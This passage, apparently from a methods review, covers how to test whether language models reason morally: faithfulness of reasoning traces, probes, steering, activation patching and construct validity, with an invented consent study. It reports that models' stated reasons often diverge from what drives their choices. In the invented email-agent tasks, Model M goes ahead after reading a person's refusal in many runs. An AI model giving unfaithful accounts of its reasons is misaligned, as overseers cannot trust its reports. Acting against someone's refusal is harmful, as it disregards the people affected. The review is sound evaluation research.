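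The labels also did not match the decisions well. The models saved more people when their reasons were more deontological. In particular, models that often appealed to equality before deciding tended to save the larger group. Equality was labeled a deontological reason, but someone who thinks all lives count equally may save five people instead of one because of that belief, and utilitarians also count everyone equally.

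Part of the shift could arise because a model lists reasons for both options before deciding, but afterwards gives only reasons for the one it chose. The earlier mix of reasons would then be closer to an even split, as it was on average. This doesn't explain the result for dilemmas about men and women, where the gap was further from zero before the decision (−0.143) than after it (−0.003).

Samway and colleagues suggest that when models decide first, they rely more on learned associations and justify the decision afterwards. They also found that reasons given before a decision predicted it better than reasons given after it. But these correlations compare whole models. A model that often mentions the number of lives may also often save larger groups, but this does not show that mentioning the number caused any particular decision. Samway and colleagues accept that they cannot establish causality.

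The pattern is also not a general feature of reasoning traces. In five of six pairs, the reasoning model gave more consequentialist reasons than a similar model that was only prompted to think step by step. All models also gave more consequentialist reasons when the groups differed in size, which is reasonable because "save more lives" cannot decide between two groups of equal size.

### Switching between ethical theories

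A trace may also change its moral approach halfway through. Huang, Kwak and An, in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-5, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to reason about 1,200 moral scenarios in four steps:

1. Identify the moral issue.
2. Consider intentions and context.
3. Evaluate the situation from multiple perspectives.
4. Combine the analysis into a judgement.

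GPT-OSS-120B then divided 100 points among five ethical theories for each step. The theories were Kant's deontology, Bentham's utilitarianism, Aristotle's virtue ethics and two theories that base morality on agreement between people. The theory with the most points counted as dominant, and a switch occurred when the dominant theory changed from one step to the next.

The dominant theory changed between consecutive steps 55.4% to 57.7% of the time and stayed the same throughout in only 16.4% to 17.8% of traces. In all three models, utilitarianism had the highest average score at the third step. Huang, Kwak and An note that the instruction to consider multiple perspectives may have encouraged this.

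Two steps can count as a complete switch between theories even when they draw on nearly the same mixture. The points were shared among five theories, and the dominant one typically received only about 35. If one step gets 35 points for deontology and 30 for utilitarianism, and the next gets 30 and 35, that is a switch. The average mixture was close to an even split, which could mean that the models used several theories or that GPT-OSS-120B could not tell which theory a step belonged to.

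The scores for whether switches made sense are even less certain. A trace received up to 1 point if its switches were justified, and exactly 1 if it had none. For Llama, 17.7% of traces had no switches, but the average over all traces was only 0.191, so the traces with switches must have averaged about 0.02. Human annotators, by contrast, considered switches logically justified in 94.4% of 90 judgements. They also rated steady and switching traces equally coherent on average, at about 81 out of 100, though Huang, Kwak and An warn that this rating may have been too crude to detect a difference.

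Some evidence links switching to unstable verdicts. The researchers tried to talk Llama and Qwen out of their verdicts in 40 cases, using three kinds of argument. The models changed or modified their judgement 88.3% of the time after a switching trace and 68.3% after a steady one. But difficult cases may explain both the switching and the instability, as they probably did when models re-examined the Reddit conflicts.

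A person who weighs several considerations would switch just as often. Someone who asks whether a doctor may reveal a patient's secret to protect a third party might think about the promise of confidentiality, then the danger, then what a trustworthy doctor would do. A moral framework can contain several principles, as long as it gives some guidance when they conflict. Accuracy also fell by 7 points when models had to keep to a single theory, which suggests that mixing theories isn't a defect in itself.

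To show that a model lacks a framework, researchers would need to look at how it resolves conflicts between moral considerations. If serious danger outweighs confidentiality for a doctor but not for a lawyer, and the cases do not differ in any way that matters, the model is probably not applying a consistent priority. If the model gives danger priority in both cases, its reasoning traces may reflect one framework even if each mentions five theories.

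### What the model names and what moves its choice

Freedman and Toni, in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, compared what models said had mattered most with what their choices implied. They used artificial choices between two drugs, two public policies or two pieces of software, rather than moral dilemmas. Each option had four attributes rated low, medium or high, and was better than the other on at least one. The models were GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano, Qwen3 14B and Ministral 3 14B, each tested with and without reasoning.

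The models had to name an option and the single most important attribute, as in "A. Safety." For each model, setting and subject, Freedman and Toni fitted a logistic regression to 4,800 choices. If p is the probability of choosing option A, then

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + β₃d₃ + β₄d₄.

Here d is the difference between the options on an attribute, with low, medium and high counting as −1, 0 and 1, and β is the weight that best fits the model's choices. The attribute contributes β times d to the choice. The constant β₀ captures any general preference for option A. The table shows one choice with invented ratings and weights and β₀ set to 0.

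| Attribute | Drug A | Drug B | Difference (d) | Weight (β) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | High | Medium | +1 | 1.2 | +1.2 |
| Adherence | Low | Medium | −1 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Safety | Medium | High | −1 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| Durability | High | Low | +2 | 0.5 | +1.0 |

The contributions add up to 0.9, which corresponds to a probability of 71%, so the regression predicts drug A. Efficacy contributes most to that prediction, so it is the inferred driver of the choice. If the model answers "A. Durability.", its choice matches the prediction, but its stated reason is durability rather than efficacy.

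On new problems, the regression predicted 80.4% of the models' choices, compared with 69.2% for a rule that weighted every attribute equally. The attribute the model named matched the driver 61.0% of the time. When Freedman and Toni asked the models, in a fresh conversation, to score how decisive each attribute was, the match rate was almost the same, at 61.3%.

The 61% is hard to interpret by itself. In the roughly 20% of cases where the regression predicted the wrong choice, the driver supports the option the model rejected, so a model that gives a reason for its actual choice will not match the driver. The highest realistic score is therefore about 80%. If the researchers drew the ratings evenly, a model that named one of its choice's advantages at random would still match the driver about 55% of the time, partly because the chosen option would have only one advantage in roughly four out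 of ten problems.

Some mismatches were also close calls, like efficacy and durability in the example. In a separate analysis based on the model's actual choice, the named attribute differed from the driver in 42% of cases in the quarter where the top two contributions were closest, and in 11% of cases in the quarter where they were furthest apart.

Freedman and Toni found stronger evidence that the stated reasons were sometimes wrong by testing 314 cases where the model named one attribute and the regression identified another. Removing the attribute the regression identified changed the choice 59.2% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the attribute the model named. The models did not name attributes arbitrarily, though. When the researchers replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, such as the packaging's symmetry, the models named that attribute in only 0.2% to 0.3% of cases.

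On all three subjects, reasoning increased the match between the attribute that the GPT-5 and Qwen models named and the one that drove their choices. It lowered the match for Ministral, whose reasoning version was a separately trained model. Freedman and Toni conclude that the models have a weak form of superficial belief, limited to local priorities in such choices, and can only partly report these priorities. The method could work for moral cases with attributes such as consent, harm and promises. Until someone tries it, the result is a reason to check models' moral explanations against their choices, but it does not show how often those explanations are wrong.

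### Reading information with a probe

Researchers with access to a model's weights can look inside it for moral considerations. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for every token. A probe is a simple program that learns to predict a property of the text from these numbers. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the numbers contain information about that property.

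Huang, Kwak and An trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict how GPT-OSS-120B had divided its 100 points among the five theories at each step. The best probe for Llama used layer 63 of 81 and the best for Qwen used layer 17, but many other layers worked almost as well. The prediction errors were 16.8% to 22.2% lower than those of a baseline that used only the step number.

The models' states therefore contain some information about ethical theories. But the researchers recorded the states after the models had written each step, so the probe could be detecting only what the text was about. After a sentence about broken promises, we would expect the states to contain information about promises whether or not promises affect the verdict.

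A model's internal states can also contain information that its answer doesn't reflect. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) trained probes to read the direction of cause and effect from models' states, with an accuracy of at least 94%. The models often got yes-or-no questions about that direction wrong, but were nearly always right when the options were A and B. Similarly, a probe could read moral information from a model's states even if the model's verdict depended on something else.

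Counting the moral concepts active in a model does not show how it reached a verdict. In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) recorded the neurons that stood out when the model read 54 moral prompts, and found that about 5% had descriptions related to ethics. They point out that a small share does not mean ethics plays a small role, and that a strongly active neuron need not affect the answer. Researchers have to change a neuron to measure its effect on the answer.

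### Changing an answer by steering

In activation steering, researchers add something to a model's internal state while it runs:

h′ = h + αv,

where h is the original state at a certain layer, v is a direction (a list of numbers of the same length), and α sets the strength. If the answers change, the direction can affect them.

Sauter and Schirmer used this method to control how strongly Llama 3.1 8B responded to added reasons. In the kidnapping dilemma, for example, they recorded the model's state at the end of the prompt when the hostages were strangers and again when they were "your family", then subtracted the first from the second. This cancels much of what the two versions share. They averaged the differences over 106 scenarios, giving more weight to those in which the change had shifted the model's answer toward breaking the moral rule. They did the same for the consequentialist and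 emotional variations.

They then tested the three directions on 32 new scenarios. With positive values of α, the added reasons shifted the model's answers further towards breaking the rule, while with negative values the shifts shrank to zero and then reversed. Scores on general tests fell by only 1 to 3 percentage points, so the intervention left the model's general abilities largely intact.

The directions clearly influence this model's moral choices, but what they represent is less clear. Because of the weighting, the family direction may partly represent "break the rule" instead of "these people are close to you". The reversal fits this, since removing only the information about family should return the answers to those for strangers, not push them further. Subtracting too much could also have caused the reversal. A useful control would be to test whether the family direction has the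 same effect on dilemmas that involve no relationships.

Other studies have found steerable moral directions in more models. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) looked at 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and found directions for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Adding these directions changed the models' moral answers predictably.

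But the effects of steering are not always consistent. Huang, Kwak and An steered two models using the difference between steady and switching traces. Before steering, both models were slightly more accurate when they kept to one dominant theory. Steering increased this advantage from 2.8 to 4.0 percentage points in Qwen and eliminated it in Llama. The researchers compressed the models for the steered runs but not for the unsteered runs, so compression may have caused some of the change.

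Even if steering a model along a direction reliably changed its verdicts, that would not show that the model normally uses the direction to reach them. A probe can find information that is normally present in the model, but it does not show that the model uses that information. Finding the same direction with both methods would be better evidence, but the model might still reach its usual verdicts in another way.

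### Testing what the model normally uses

To test how a model normally uses its internal states, researchers can copy a state it produced in one case into its run on a similar case. *PatchLens* (2026) explains this method, called activation patching, with two unfinished sentences. A model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Researchers run the Colosseum sentence again, but replace the state at one layer and position with the state from the Eiffel Tower sentence. If the answer moves towards "Paris", the copied state carried information that can change the answer.

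Removing a component is another useful test. If the verdict depends on that component in ordinary runs, removing it should weaken the verdict. Researchers also need to check that the removal does not damage unrelated answers and that the component responds to morality rather than to something that usually accompanies it.

Liga, Yu and Magnini, in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, combined these methods on 14 open-source models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They wrote pairs of short phrases that differed in one respect, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Some pairs concerned morality, and others etiquette, prudence, beauty or the quality of evidence. Five people checked the categories without knowing which one the researchers had intended.

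In each model, the researchers found ten attention heads (components that bring in information from earlier tokens) whose output changed moral answers when copied. Removing these heads reduced the model's preference for the better phrase by a fifth to a quarter. On 400 scenarios from an existing ethics test, it reduced the difference between acceptable and unacceptable acts by 37% to 39%, compared with 1% to 3% for ten random heads. The models evidently use these heads when they judge conduct.

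But the heads mattered just as much for judging a rude remark or a risky shortcut as for judging a theft. When the prompt included the word "morally", they accounted for the same share of the total effect for moral norms as for other norms. They seem to be part of a general system for evaluating things. Other internal features that had looked moral mostly responded to the word "morally" itself.

The models distinguished moral standards from the others, and this had a small effect on their verdicts. In seven of the eight models tested, removing or replacing the relevant direction weakened the preference in moral pairs by 2% to 11%, and had less effect or none on the other pairs. The experiments used unfinished sentences and small models, so they provide little evidence of how a large model reasons through a dilemma.

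A general system for evaluation could still apply moral principles, just as a person might use the same mental abilities to judge a theft and a bad argument. To find out whether a model applies a principle about consent, researchers would have to intervene on its information about consent in particular. In the case of the nurse who reads a neighbour's medical records, they could write one version in which the neighbour asked her to look and another in which the neighbour didn't, then copy the internal state that represents consent from the first version into the second. If the model applies the principle, it should then condemn the nurse less, and copying in the other direction should make it condemn her more.

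Removing the information should make the verdict depend less on whether the neighbour agreed, but the verdict should still depend on harm and dishonesty. The same intervention should also work for the bank clerk who reads a customer's statements and for other new cases where permission matters, but not where someone gave permission only under threat.

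## What evidence each claim would need

Researchers could copy information about consent from one case to another to help show how a model reaches its verdicts. They don't need this experiment to show that the verdicts changed or will probably change in the same way next week. Psychologists have worked on matching evidence to claims since the 1950s because they also use test answers to draw conclusions about things they cannot observe, such as anxiety.

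### Three ways to justify an interpretation

Cronbach and Meehl argued in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955) that researchers should justify an interpretation with a network of expected relations. In one of their examples, scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure anxiety or academic ambition. The scores also correlate with fellow students' ratings of tenseness (0.45) and with how badly people think after painful electric shocks (0.55), but hardly at all with career aims. Anxiety explains this pattern much better than ambition.

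Correct predictions about very different behaviours are stronger evidence than correct predictions about similar ones, because a rival explanation is less likely to fit them all. If a model seems to respect consent in ten trolley problems, an eleventh adds little evidence. A more informative test would be to have the model manage someone's email and see what it does when it finds a message refusing an appointment.

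Cronbach and Meehl give three possible reasons for a failed prediction: the test does not measure the property, the theory behind the prediction is wrong, or the experiment was a poor test of the prediction. Researchers may revise the theory, but they must then test the revised version on new data, because otherwise they could save any claim by adding exceptions.

Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, treats an interpretation as a chain of inferences, each with its own assumptions. For example, a college might use an algebra test to place students in calculus or a remedial course. The college assumes that calculus requires algebra, that the test measures the right algebra, and that the pass mark is in the right place. It also assumes that the remedial course works, because otherwise there is no good reason to send anyone there, however accurate the test is.

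The chain for a moral verdict might start from the finding that permission made a model more likely to excuse the mother who read her son's messages. Researchers might then infer that:

- the effect will recur in other runs and wordings (generalisation);
- the model will give users similar advice (extrapolation);
- it gives weight to permission in general (an inference based on theory);
- a company can safely use it in an app for parents (a decision).

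Kane recommends testing the most doubtful assumptions first, and warns that researchers otherwise tend to collect whatever evidence is most convenient. With language models, the most convenient evidence is usually more runs of the same prompt, which soon stop helping. Didenko and colleagues cite an analysis in which a measure of how well scores generalise rose only from 0.347 to 0.365 when the number of runs increased from 1 to 20.

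Lin's (2025) *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* applies these ideas to language models and adds rules for experiments on cause and effect, in what Lin calls a dual-validity framework. The framework requires both kinds of evidence when researchers treat the same answer as a measure of some property and as the result of an experiment. The amount of evidence required increases from claims that a model can sort texts reliably to claims that it works like a human mind.

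Reliability comes first because it limits every later result. As Lin explains, the observed correlation between a test and anything else cannot exceed the square root of the test's reliability:

highest possible correlation = √reliability.

A test with a reliability of 0.40 can correlate at no more than 0.63 with a model's advice, even if the property it measures completely determines that advice. A weak correlation may just mean that the test is noisy. Researchers often cannot check this, since Didenko and colleagues found that only three of 14 earlier tests of models' values came with reliability statistics.

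*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares Cronbach and Meehl's network approach with Kane's approach and the strict causal view of validity. Freiesleben prefers the network approach because the strict view requires proof that something like "reasoning" exists inside a model, while Kane's approach offers little help in deciding what "reasoning" means. The psychologist Denny Borsboom objects that networks in psychology are rarely rich enough to pick out one property. Freiesleben replies that researchers can give one language model far more tests than they could give a person.

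More tests will help only if rival explanations predict different results. A network of such tests is a good way to support claims about a model's dispositions or moral framework, but a claim about how it reasons also needs causal evidence.

### Evidence for the five claims

| Claim | Evidence required | Main rival explanation | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The outputs moved | Enough runs of both versions, close together in time, with refusals counted | Variation between runs, or a change in the company's software | Repeating the base prompt shifts the answers just as much |
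| The changed feature moved them | Matched cases that differ only in that feature, and control edits with similar wording | Some other effect of the edit | A control edit shifts the answers just as much |
| The model has a stable disposition | The same shift with new wording, labels, cases and dates, across the range claimed | Response bias, or a habit tied to one format | The shift disappears or reverses within that range |
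| A moral framework organises its verdicts | Correct predictions, written in advance, for new and varied cases, including conflicts between principles | Separate habits, or a different principle that fits the same verdicts | A rival principle or a list of habits predicts the new verdicts at least as well |
| The model reasons morally | Interventions showing that moral considerations affect the verdict through the steps leading to it | Recall of similar text, with reasons added to fit | Changing the model's information about those considerations leaves the verdict the same |

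Matched cases are hard to write because a model may infer more from an edit than the researchers intended. Lin describes an experiment in which researchers told a model that a product cost $8 instead of $5. The model seemed to assume that competitors' prices and past prices had changed too, and the simulated customers at first became more likely to buy as the price rose. A model told that someone refused help may likewise infer that the helper acted in secret. Researchers can state that the helper did not, but that draws attention to secrecy.

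### An invented study of consent

The models, cases and results in this study are all invented. The researchers want to know whether Model M gives consent priority over welfare, by which they mean that it usually calls an act wrong when the person it would benefit has refused it, even if the benefit is large.

The researchers write 40 situations. In one, Nadia logs into her brother's bank account and uses his savings to pay off his credit card, which saves him interest. One version includes the sentence "He had told her to go ahead," and the other includes "He had told her not to go ahead." They also vary the benefit, as Ajayi and colleagues did with their graded outcomes, so Nadia saves her brother $50, $500 or $5,000.

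This gives 240 prompts. The researchers put each one in four formats, combining two answer orders with two sets of labels, so that the kind of response bias Meyer and colleagues measured cannot favour either verdict. They run each format five times, which gives 4,800 answers, and repeat everything two weeks later.

The researchers also reword the agreement as "He had told her not to hesitate," which keeps its meaning but shares the words "told her not to" with the refusal. Haas and colleagues proposed this approach of testing relevant and irrelevant changes to the same case. The researchers give the same prompts to a second model, Model N. The table shows how much each change shifted the share of "wrong" verdicts.

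| Change | Model M | Model N |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal instead of agreement | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Reworded agreement | 0.03 | 0.35 |
| Same prompts two weeks later | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Model M responds to whether the brother agreed. Model N condemns Nadia almost as often when he told her not to hesitate as when he refused, so it seems to respond mainly to the words "told her not to". Model N's answers are as stable over time as Model M's, so repeating the original test would not have revealed the problem.

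Model N may also respond to consent. To test this, the researchers could write refusals without those words, such as "He had told her to leave it alone." If these also raised the share of "wrong" verdicts by 0.40, Model N would be responding to consent too. Lin recommends designs like this, which combine every meaning with every wording.

The uncertainty in Model M's shift depends mainly on the number of situations. Suppose the shift varies between situations with a standard deviation of 0.25. With 40 situations, the standard error is 0.25/√40, or about 0.04, and the plausible range for the average is 0.32 to 0.48. If the researchers treated all 4,800 answers as independent, they would get a standard error of 0.013, about a third of the correct figure. To halve the uncertainty, they would need about 160 situations.

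The 0.40 shift does not yet show that consent has priority, because it comes from comparing cases with equal benefits. The researchers also need to see what happens as the benefit grows:

| Benefit | "Wrong" after agreement | "Wrong" after refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 34% | 76% |
| Moderate | 28% | 69% |
| Large | 22% | 59% |

Model M condemns most acts that the person refused, even when the benefit is large. This is good evidence that the model is disposed to put consent before welfare in everyday situations like these. But the rate of condemnation falls by 17 percentage points as the benefit grows, so the priority is not absolute. If Nadia were saving her brother's life instead of his money, the model might well approve.

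### What Model M's shifts leave open

Model M could have this disposition without holding a principle about consent. Developers train language models to follow instructions, so Model M might condemn anyone who ignores an instruction. That habit would also lead it to condemn Nadia when her brother told her not to go ahead.

The researchers therefore write 30 new cases and record what each explanation predicts before they test the model on them. In one case, a man tells his sister to use his savings, but only because she has threatened him. The consent principle predicts "wrong", because he did not agree freely. The instruction rule predicts "acceptable", because she did what he told her.

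The consent principle correctly predicts 25 of the 30 verdicts, and the instruction rule 19. Only the 12 cases in which their predictions differ can help to choose between them. The consent principle is right in nine of these and the instruction rule in three. If each were equally likely to be right in these cases, the consent principle would still be right in at least nine of the 12 about 7% of the time. The researchers should write more cases in which the predictions differ.

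Even a clear result in favor of consent would support only one principle. To claim that the model holds a moral framework, the researchers would also have to test how it answers when consent conflicts with other considerations, such as harm to a third person or a promise.

Next, the researchers test what Model M does when it acts for a user. They give it access to an email account and ask it to carry out 20 tasks, such as signing up the user's mother for meal deliveries. An email from the mother either welcomes the idea or says she doesn't want it. The researchers run each version of each task ten times.

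The model signed her up, or did the equivalent in the other tasks, in 180 of 200 runs when the person agreed and in 120 of 200 when the person refused. In 50 of those 120 runs it never opened the email, which shows carelessness rather than disregard for the refusal. It read the email in the other 150 refusal runs and still went ahead in 70 of them (47%). Consent evidently affects what the model does, but the researchers cannot claim that it has priority over the user's request. They could propose that Model M puts consent before welfare but not before a user's instructions, and test that on new tasks.

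None of these results shows how the model reached its verdicts. Suppose the researchers have access to its weights and run the version in which the brother refused, but with the internal state that represents consent copied in from the version in which he agreed. Across the 40 situations, this reduces the shift from 0.40 to 0.10. Copying a state that represents an irrelevant detail, such as the colour of the bank card, leaves the shift at 0.39. Copying the consent state also does not affect the model's verdicts on unrelated lies.

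This is good evidence that information about consent helps to produce the verdicts. But a single learned association between "refused" and "wrong" could give the same result without the model weighing anything. To support a claim of moral reasoning, even in the thin sense, the researchers would have to find a later step that combines information about consent and benefit. Disrupting that step should make the verdict less sensitive to both.

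Someone who uses "moral reasoning" in the thick sense would still want evidence that the model understands consent as a reason. Cronbach and Meehl describe a similar disagreement about aggressiveness. If one psychologist counts only open assaults as aggressiveness and another also counts repressed hostility, the same evidence can convince the first that a test doesn't measure aggressiveness and the second that it does. Researchers need to say which sense of "reasoning" they mean before they collect evidence.

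Lin requires interventions on a language model's internals only when researchers use the model to explain human thought. For claims about a model's own behaviour, Lin accepts weaker evidence about how it produces answers, such as its response to small changes in the prompt. A claim that the model reasons morally goes beyond behaviour, so it needs interventions too. Outside researchers usually cannot intervene on the internals of models whose weights are secret, so their claims about reasoning should be cautious.

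### How much evidence is enough

Cronbach and Meehl note that an employer does not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, as long as a test with blocks predicts something the employer does care about. Similarly, a company that wants to predict a model's answers in one product does not need a test that shows how the model reasons, as long as the test predicts those answers.

Suppose a care provider runs a chatbot for relatives of elderly people and wants to know how often it will advise them to override an elderly person's refusal. The provider should test the chatbot on real users' questions, with its own system prompt and filters in place, and let it answer freely. If none of 300 randomly chosen conversations contains such advice, the true rate is probably below 1% (the upper limit with 95% confidence is about 3 divided by the number of conversations). The provider does not need to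 know whether the model has a moral framework, because the prediction would hold even if the model only had a crude habit of telling everyone to wait, as long as that habit was stable.

The result would apply only to this product, and the provider would need to repeat the test after updates. Himmelreich recommends also recording any code that identifies the configuration behind each answer. A questionnaire would be a poor substitute for the conversations. Didenko and colleagues cite a study in which the typical correlation between a model's questionnaire answers and its free-text responses to situations was only 0.04.

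"Model M understands consent" is a much larger claim. Freiesleben points out that people interpret words such as "reasoning" much as they would for a person. Readers would expect the model to notice pressure from an employer, to know that a child cannot agree to everything an adult can, and to explain why permission for one thing does not cover another. Each expectation could be false, so evidence for the claim would have to cover a similar range of abilities.

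According to Kane, a decision based on a test also depends partly on how good or bad the possible outcomes are. A greeting-card company and a hospital could therefore reasonably make different decisions from the same evidence about Model M.

Researchers should decide in advance how precise the result has to be. Lin suggests, for example, collecting data until the 95% confidence interval for an average score extends no more than 0.2 points either side of the average on a five-point scale. This prevents researchers from stopping as soon as they like the result.

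### Wording a conclusion

Lin suggests naming a property after the behaviour researchers measured, unless they have evidence for a stronger claim. For Model M, "sensitivity to refusal" would be a suitable name. "Consent-like priority" would need an argument that the pattern plays a similar role to respect for consent in people. "Respect for consent" would need evidence that the test measures the same thing in the model as in people, and researchers rarely have that evidence.

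The table gives sentences that the invented study would support, with stronger ones that it would not.

| Evidence | Supported | Too strong |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | "The share of 'wrong' verdicts was 28% after agreement and 68% after refusal." | "Model M values consent." |
| Reworded agreement | "The refusal itself, and not just the words 'told her not to', raised the share of 'wrong' verdicts." | "Model M cares what people want." |
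| Four formats, three benefits, two dates | "In forced choices about everyday help, Model M tends to condemn acts that the person refused, even if they bring a large benefit." | "Model M always puts consent before welfare." |
| New cases | "A consent principle predicted 25 of 30 new verdicts, but a rule about following instructions remains possible." | "Model M has a moral framework based on consent." |
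| Tasks with email | "Model M was less likely to go ahead after a refusal, but often did so anyway." | "Model M will not act without consent." |
| Internal intervention | "Information about consent inside Model M helps to produce these verdicts." | "Model M reasons about consent." |

A report on Model N could fairly say that refusal raised the share of "wrong" verdicts by 0.40, but a rewording that still meant agreement raised it by 0.35, so most of the shift may come from the wording.

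A short qualification is often enough to make a sentence accurate. If a paper adds "in forced choices about everyday help", readers know that the model wasn't tested on surgery or in free conversation. A general warning that "results may not generalise" is less useful, because readers can't tell from it which uses of the result are doubtful. Cronbach and Meehl ask researchers to state the interpretation they propose, how well they think the evidence supports it, and which alternatives they considered and rejected. In a paper on Model M, that would include the instruction rule and the 12 cases used to test it.
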